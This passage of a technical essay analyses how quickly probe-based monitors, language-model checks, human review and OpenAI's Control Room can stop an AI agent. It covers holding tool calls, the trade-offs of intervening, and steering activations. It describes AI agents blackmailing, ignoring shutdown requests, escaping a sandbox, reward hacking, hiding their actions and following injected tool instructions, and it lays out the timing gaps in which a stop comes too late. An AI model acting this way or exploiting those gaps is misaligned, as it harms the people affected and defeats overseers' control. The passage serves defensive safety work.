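| Check by a language model | at least 2 seconds | assumed verdict of 100 tokens |
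| Check by a person | 3 minutes to an hour | one incident and a company's targets |
| Carrying out the stop | up to 35 seconds | a company's stated maximum |

### Reading and scoring the activations

Gao timed the capture of activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. With one input at a time, a forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers) took about 26 milliseconds, and capturing the layer added no measurable delay. With eight inputs at once, capturing added 0.067% to the time. If generation slowed by that much throughout, the ten-minute example run would take 0.4 seconds longer. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text. A monitor that scores each token as the model writes it can discard each activation immediately, so it needs much less memory.

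Gao measured only the capture of activations, but running a linear probe on them adds very little computation. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, the probe does about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a 7-billion-parameter model does roughly 7 billion. Kramár and colleagues found that their more elaborate probes for Gemini cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

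The aggregation rule takes up more of the time available to stop the agent than the computation does. A moving average takes 0.28 seconds, and a rule that scores only complete steps takes six seconds.

Some probes also need activations that the model would not otherwise compute. *Telling FIBS*, for example, inserts a question that is not part of the agent's task, so the monitor has to run the question and both possible replies through the model after each tool call. If the question and replies total 40 tokens, that adds 2,400 tokens over 60 steps, or 8% of the run's length. The added delay is proportionally smaller because a model can read 40 tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

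This takes little compute because the model normally caches its intermediate results for the conversation so far and processes only the new text. If the chat format deletes the agent's earlier reasoning, as the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 formats do by default, the cached results after the first deletion no longer match the text, and the model has to process that part again. Rereading the whole conversation after every step could take up to 915,000 tokens over the run, about 30 times the run's length.

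An adapted probe needs a second pass because its added weights change the activations, while the agent has to keep running on its original weights. The second pass can stop at the layer the probe reads. In the 32-layer models that De Negri and colleagues studied, the adapted probes they selected read layer 6 of Llama, layer 11 of Mistral and layer 30 of Apertus, counting from 0, so the pass covers 22% of the layers in Llama, 38% in Mistral and 97% in Apertus. A second processor can run this pass while the agent continues, so adaptation may add more computation than delay.

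Repetition loops leave little time to stop the agent, since the median lead on Apertus and Llama was under five seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### A second check by a language model

A probe's alarm is often false, so a builder may want a slower and more accurate monitor to confirm it before anything happens to the run. A cascade does this by using the cheap monitor on everything and the expensive one only on uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score:

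| Probe score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | harmless |
| Between the thresholds | whatever the language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | harmful |

They paired their cyberattack probe with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the cascade sent 8% of cases to Flash, its error was lower than either monitor's alone. This error is a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks, and false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably describes a cascade that sends fewer cases to Flash, because checking 8% of equally long cases would cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of them.

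The error bars are wide, so the evidence that the cascade lowers cost is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. The cascade screens user requests, and the researchers did not test it on an agent's own plans. A reviewer must read more text, and probably needs more time, to judge a long run than a single request.

OpenAI uses a longer cascade on its own agents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that score every token and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored computation, though it varies widely between workloads. Since the classifiers use so little computation, the later stages probably account for most of the overhead.

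By late October the system had four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The first uses activation probes that OpenAI set to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. In the second, a model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then reconstruct the whole sequence of events. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass as harmless, which helps it find what they miss.

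But OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex, a coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that the probes flagged so much of this activity that they saved little work. The reviewing model checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, an interval in which the example run could finish three times.

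### Human review and the stop order

OpenAI's August targets allow 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Even if staff decide much faster than that, they can't complete a review in the 36 seconds available.

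In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after some confusion over whether it should have stopped. Detection and the start of review took only about a tenth of the total time, so a rule settled in advance about which alarms stop a run would have helped much more than a faster probe.

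Other acts leave far more time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, and later breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. Business Today reports that in the replay the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, which would have left ample time for an hour of human review. The replay is a weak test of how soon the system would catch something new, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response to this incident. Both cases also concern unauthorised access, not resistance to shutdown.

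In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for carrying out the stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job on the company's research computers has an ID. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that the software running the model checks with Control Room before fulfilling a request, and Control Room rejects requests from a stopped job.

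Stopping the agent therefore doesn't require its cooperation. Most of the non-compliant agents in the ShutdownMod trials just kept working after a shutdown request. A system like this could stop them without a probe, since the operator already knows they should have stopped.

The 35-second delay is a maximum. According to NDTV, it comes from a caching layer that Control Room needs to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If an order is equally likely to arrive at any point in a permission's lifetime, the average delay would be about half the maximum, but a builder who wants a guarantee has to plan for the full 35 seconds.

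### Fitting the stop into the example

Suppose the moving average raises its alarm 14 tokens into the signal, at token 214 of step 30. The agent still has 1,786 tokens to write before the email call is complete, which takes 35.7 seconds. If the alarm immediately triggers a stop order that takes 35 seconds, the output ends 0.7 seconds before the agent would have finished the call. The table compares this with later alarms. A negative number means the stop comes too late.

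| First alarm | Seconds left | Spare seconds after a 35-second stop | Spare seconds with a 2-second check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tokens into the signal | 35.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| End of step 30 | 30.0 | −5.0 | −7.0 |
| End of step 32 | 10.0 | −25.0 | −27.0 |
| Onset, at token 400 of step 33 | 2.0 | −33.0 | −35.0 |

Only the fastest alarm leaves enough time to stop the agent, and only if the stop happens without a check first. Stopping automatically is hard to justify when most alarms are false. The two-second estimate for a check is optimistic, because it includes the time to write a 100-token verdict but not the time to read 14,714 tokens of the run.

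The 0.7-second margin may not exist either. If the software checks for permission only at the start of a request and lets a reply finish once it has begun, the order to stop has to take effect before step 33 starts at 320 seconds, which is 25.7 seconds after the alarm.

Stopping the model's output can also fail to stop a tool call that the model has already written. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) notes that the job's own code keeps running after Control Room marks the job as stopped. If that code includes the harness, the harness could still send an email that the agent finished writing just before the stop. Builders should therefore ensure that a stop order also reaches the harness.

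### Holding a tool call until the check is done

The harness can avoid this race by holding a tool call until the monitor has cleared it. The email then stays unsent however long the check takes, so an alarm in step 33 can still prevent the harm.

The main question is which calls to hold. For a rough comparison, suppose that a language model check takes two seconds and catches 90% of harmful calls, and that a probe flags 80% of blackmail runs before the email call and 8% of the tool calls in harmless runs. Suppose also that each step has one tool call and that five of the 60 calls are irreversible. These figures are invented. The third row of the table also assumes that the probe and the language model make mistakes independently.

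| Policy | Delay added to a harmless run | Chance of stopping the email |
|---|---|---|
| Score every token and order a stop at the first alarm | almost none, unless a false alarm ends the run | 80% if the stop is fast enough, otherwise 0% |
| Check before every tool call | 120 seconds (20%) | 90% |
| Check only the calls that the probe flags | about 10 seconds (1.6%) | 72% |
| Check only before irreversible calls | 10 seconds (1.7%) | 90% |
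| Review the run afterwards | none | 0% |

Checking only irreversible calls looks best here only because sending an email obviously belongs on a list of such calls. In Gemini's covert sabotage run, the agent planted a file of zeros for a later job to load. Writing a file is usually easy to reverse, so the list might well not have included it. Most sabotage of an agent's own work similarly has no single step that is obviously final.

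It therefore makes sense to hold every irreversible call and any other call that the probe flags. In the example, this would add at most about 20 seconds to a harmless run. It would catch 90% of harmful calls on the list and 72% of those outside it. The probe is too unreliable to end a run, but it is useful here because a false alarm adds only two seconds.

Reviewing the run afterwards can also find calls that should be on the list and keep the agent from doing the same thing in its next run, though it can't recall the email.

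An early alarm can shorten the hold. If the probe flags step 30 and a language model starts to examine the run at once, the model has more than half a minute before the email call is ready. But the monitor should not end the run on the basis of that early check alone. In the invented resampling results, 59 of 100 continuations from the end of step 30 dropped the idea of blackmail, so ending the run there would often stop an agent that was about to carry on with its work. The monitor can instead hold the call until it has judged the email itself.

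A hold also gives a person time to review the call, but it slows the run. If five irreversible calls each waited three minutes for a person, the ten-minute run would take 25 minutes, so people can realistically review only the few calls that the language model has already flagged. Gao points out that the study did not measure the downsides of human review or of blocking an action, so builders will have to measure both on their own agents.

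The builder also has to decide what happens when the monitor breaks. If Control Room goes down, it stops model output. Under the same rule, held calls would wait until the monitor recovers. This is safer than letting calls through unchecked, but a fault in the monitor can then halt every agent at once. A compromise is to let only reversible calls proceed during an outage.

### Faster agents, parallel agents and batched calls

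A token lead is worth less time on a faster model. The table converts the 1,786 tokens left after the alarm in step 30.

| Tokens a second | Seconds left |
|---|---|
| 50 | 35.7 |
| 100 | 17.9 |
| 200 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 3.6 |

A 35-second stop is fast enough only if the agent generates no more than about 51 tokens a second. The agent makes three tool calls between the alarm and the email, and if each takes five seconds to return, the time available to stop it at 50 tokens a second grows from 35.7 to 50.7 seconds. It is therefore better to report lead times both in tokens and in seconds measured on the real system.

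Holding calls for a check protects against harm at any model speed, but the checks take up a larger share of the run as models get faster. At 500 tokens a second, the example run takes one minute, and a two-second check before each of its 60 calls would triple that. There is therefore a stronger reason to check only selected calls when models are faster.

Parallel agents leave less time to stop them because they divide the work. If four agents could share the remaining 1,786 tokens equally, they would finish in 8.9 seconds instead of 35.7. Real tasks rarely divide that evenly, but one agent could search a mailbox while another drafts a message. The stop order then has to reach every agent. A system that stops a whole job by its ID can do this if the agents share that ID. If a monitor stops only the agent that triggered the alarm, the others keep running.

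False alarms also take up reviewers' time. If 1,000 agents each complete six runs an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run produces 60 false alarms an hour. If each takes a person three minutes to dismiss, they occupy three people full time, and with only two people on duty the queue grows steadily. How long a real alarm waits then depends mostly on how many false ones came before it. A language model in the middle of the cascade shortens this queue. A stricter threshold does too, but it misses more harmful runs.

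Batched tool calls give a monitor fewer chances to step in. Many agents can write several calls in one reply, and a single call can run a script with many actions. If the blackmailing agent put its last three calls into one reply at the end of step 31, the alarm in step 30 would leave 15.7 seconds instead of 35.7, and the harness would have only one chance to hold the calls. The harness should check the whole batch before executing any of it, because calls that look harmless separately may be harmful together.

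Builders can also gain time by delaying the point of no return. The one-minute hold on outgoing mail described earlier would extend the time available after the first alarm from 35.7 to 95.7 seconds. The 35-second stop would then leave about a minute for a language model to check the alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further, saying that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access. An agent in such an environment can write a threatening email but would have to break out to send it.

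## Whether stopping or steering the agent helps

An alarm that comes in time can still make things worse, because the response may spoil a run that was going well. The table lists five responses and the downside of each when the alarm is false. The times come from the 60-step blackmail example.

| Response | What it does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | ends all further work | the rest of the run, and perhaps a restart |
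| Hold one action | delays a tool call until a check clears it | about 2 seconds for a language-model check |
| Ask a person | leaves the decision to a reviewer | 3 minutes or more, and the reviewer's time |
| Resample the step | discards the step, restores the earlier state and lets the agent try again | about 10 seconds a step, and the risk of replacing a good action with a bad one |
| Steer the activations | changes the model's internal numbers as it writes | possibly garbled text or a failed task |

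Resampling has to restart from a point early enough in the run to change the outcome. In the invented results for the example run, 97 of 100 continuations from the end of step 32 ended in blackmail, so discarding the email in step 33 and trying again would usually produce another threat. The number falls to 41 when resampling from the end of step 30, and to 9 from the end of step 29.

### When intervening pays

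In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness acts on accurate alarms. Their monitor, called a critic, is a small language model that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. The failures were ordinary ones, such as wrong answers, rather than resistance.

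The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, interventions lowered the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64% to about 38% at best. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell from 57% to between 50% and 55%, although the critic's AUROC for that agent was 0.98. GLM-4.7's fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

To explain this, the researchers compare each task's outcome with and without intervention. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

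change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when

p > d / (r + d).

Here are two cases for Qwen. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent usually fails.

| | HotPotQA, one set of 100 tasks | ALFWorld, 50-task pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without intervention (p) | 42% | 89.3% |
| Failures recovered (r) | 7 of 42, or 16.7% | 12% |
| Successes disrupted (d) | 11 of 58, or 19.0% | 56% |
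| Failure rate needed, d / (r + d) | 53% | 82% |
| Change in success rate | −4 points | +4.7 points |

Intervention helped on ALFWorld even though it made more than half of the otherwise successful runs fail, because few runs would have succeeded without it. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best gain was 2.8 points. The pilot's disruption rate is very uncertain because only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded in each pass.

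Some of these recoveries and disruptions happen by chance. When Vasudev and colleagues took the better of two ordinary Qwen runs on each HotPotQA task, success rose by 11 points. Repeating the runs would turn failure into success on about 11 of every 100 tasks, and success into failure on about as many. So a pilot should repeat some runs without intervention to measure how much of r and d comes from the intervention.

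The high AUROC did not prevent unnecessary interruptions. In the HotPotQA case, 78 of the 100 tasks received at least three interventions, although only 42 would have failed, so at least 36 of the interrupted tasks would have succeeded without them. All the disruptions in the study affected runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately had the right answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead. MiniMax used up its steps without answering in 46% of runs, compared with 3% normally.

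Better prediction would have helped only a little. Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic triggered interventions, and 49% when they were triggered at random at the same rate. Even if the harness had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents.

These tests treat a missed failure and a spoiled success as equally bad, which is wrong for sabotage. Suppose a share q of runs is harmful, each harmful act costs H, and each spoiled run costs C. If r is now the share of harmful runs that the response prevents and d the share of harmless runs that it spoils, responding pays when

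q × r × H > (1 − q) × d × C.

In the earlier case, one run in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and raises false alarms in 1% of harmless ones. If halting always prevents the harm but wastes the run when the alarm is false, it is worthwhile when one act of sabotage does more damage than losing 12.5 runs. If holding a call works equally well but does a hundredth of the damage when the alarm is false, the threshold falls to an eighth of a lost run. Serious sabotage would easily exceed both thresholds, so the paradox is a stronger argument for choosing a mild response than for ignoring the alarm.

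### When the response comes too late

*RESCUE* measured how late a response can come and still work. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm every 8 or 10 steps in runs of up to 220 steps, then resumed the run several times from each saved state. In some replays the robot just continued. In others it first followed a recovery script that made it pause, sometimes put down what it was holding, and back away.

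The recoverability horizon, a measured version of the point of no return, is the latest saved point from which the robot still has at least a 50% chance of success with the responses available. Of 66 failures by one robot model, 14 had such a point when the robot could only continue, compared with 34 when it could also use the script. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same model, using the script instead of continuing lowered the number of failures with such a point from 51 of 87 to 41.

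The horizon in the blackmail example also depends on how the harness can respond. If the harness can only let the agent continue, the horizon is the end of step 30, the last cut in the invented results from which most continuations stay harmless. If it can hold the email, the horizon is 30 seconds later, at the end of step 33.

Most of the robot monitors' alarms came after the horizon, but an alarm at a random step also fell after it in about 73% of the recoverable failures, because the horizon usually came early in the run. A high share of late alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor has poor timing.

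Run length distorted the results even more. Every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. One monitor, which measured how long the robot had gone without moving noticeably, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 when the researchers used only an early part of each run.

They also calculated how many false alarms would cancel out the monitor's savings if each alarm made the robot stop and start again. They counted a reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. In 1,000 runs, about 137 would fail and the monitor would catch about 121 of them, saving 87 steps each, or about 11 resets in total. Each false alarm uses up about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt, so nine false alarms, or 1% of the successful runs, would cancel the saving. The monitor actually stopped 7.25% of the successful runs. Even a detector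 that caught every failure at the first step would save nothing overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

The robots' failures only wasted time, so these limits do not carry over to sabotage, but the method does if the harness can restore the agent's files, mailboxes and other tools. A builder could restart a shutdown run several times from the same saved point, trying a hold, a warning and a rollback, and compare how often each prevents the harm. The builder should also try these responses on harmless runs that received the shutdown notice.

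### Steering the agent's activations

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes:

new activation = old activation + α × direction.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way.

Wilhelm and Kao steered their game-playing Qwen agents away from the reward-hacking direction. In the adapter that cheated most, steering throughout the run lowered the score earned without real success by 2.2, choices of the easy grader by 0.8, and false claims of completion by 0.9. These are selected results, and the paper gives neither the starting levels nor the change in task success, so the agent may have cheated less partly because it did less. Steering only when a score crossed a threshold, as a monitor would, worked less consistently.

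*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller figures for agents that run commands on a computer. A probe reads the activation at the last token before each action. If it fires, the system changes the ten entries of the activation that most influence the probe's output. A second language model tries about eight steering strengths, rates each resulting action for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best. The researchers tested the method on the first harmful step of each malicious task, and separately on harmless tasks that the agent could already complete.

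| Model | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Harmful actions, random direction | Broken output, unsteered and steered | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 2.4%, 28.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.3% | 4.3% | 30.4% | 4.3%, 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% | 14.3% | not tested | 0%, 14.3% | 93.2% |

On average, harmful actions fell from 86.0% to 13.4%, while broken output, such as endless repetition, rose from 2.2% to 18.5%. The agents still completed 93.4% of the harmless tasks, a fairly small loss, but one that matters if nearly all runs are harmless.

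Steering along random directions achieved about 60% of the reduction on Llama and 70% on Qwen, which suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with the probe. One likely reason is that the second model still chose the best of several attempts, which resembles resampling with a safety check. Before using steering, a builder should compare it with that simpler method.

In Anthropic's steering experiment, the closest to resistance, Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that committed blackmail in 22% of runs when it learned it would be replaced. According to the essay *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero. Anthropic's summary gives no figure for how steering affected the agent's ordinary work.

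A lower blackmail rate does not always mean less harm. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail. With strong steering the rate fell, but the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead.

Attempts to repeat the result on other models have had widely varying outcomes. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering along a direction from calm to desperate changed the blackmail rate from 67% to as low as 13% or as high as 80%. In *Gemotions*, a test on Gemma 4 31B, the rate started at 86% and only moved between 82% and 91%.

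Steering that reduces one harm can also increase another. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reviews Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering toward negative ones reduced them. A builder who steers an agent away from desperation to prevent blackmail should therefore check whether other harmful acts become more common.

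### Why a steering effect is not a warning sign

A steering experiment shows that changing a model's activations along a direction changes what the model does. But the direction can give early warning only if the score along it rises without steering before harmful acts and stays lower in comparable harmless runs.

Suppose the "desperate" score is 0.3 in every run, whether or not the agent goes on to blackmail someone. Steering it up to 0.9 might still make blackmail much more common, but a monitor using the unsteered score would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Steering can also push activations further than they ever go in ordinary runs.

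Luo and colleagues found a case of this gap, in which a direction could be used to control the agent's behaviour but not to reliably detect when to intervene. They tested the Qwen agent on harmless tasks in which a tool result contained malicious instructions. The probe did not reliably fire, but when the researchers applied the steering at that step themselves, the share of successful attacks fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, with no broken output.

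A direction in a model's activations may be useful to a monitor even if it fails as a steering tool. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, blackmail could be read from one direction, but adding or subtracting that direction barely changed the blackmail rate. Removing it entirely stopped the blackmail only because the model then wrote gibberish.

Luo and colleagues also tested early warning directly by applying their probe to the step before a harmful one. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps for Llama and 30 of 31 for Qwen. But this test contained no harmless steps, so a probe that flagged every step would have scored 100%. The user's request was also malicious from the start, unlike a run in which the agent learns halfway through that it will be replaced.

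Anthropic suggests using spikes in desperation as an early warning. Peiris argues that the model's representation of its situation, such as having few options left, may drive the behaviour, and that the emotion directions may only partly reflect it. In Mythos Preview's failed tasks, the desperation score rose while the model was stuck and fell once it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. A monitor might catch the rise, but it would probably also flag many agents that get stuck on a hard task and never cheat. It could also miss a calm, planned deception. Anthropic's report describes episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done, but gives no emotion scores for them. Peiris proposes measuring those scores, which would show whether an emotion-based monitor could have detected the concealment.
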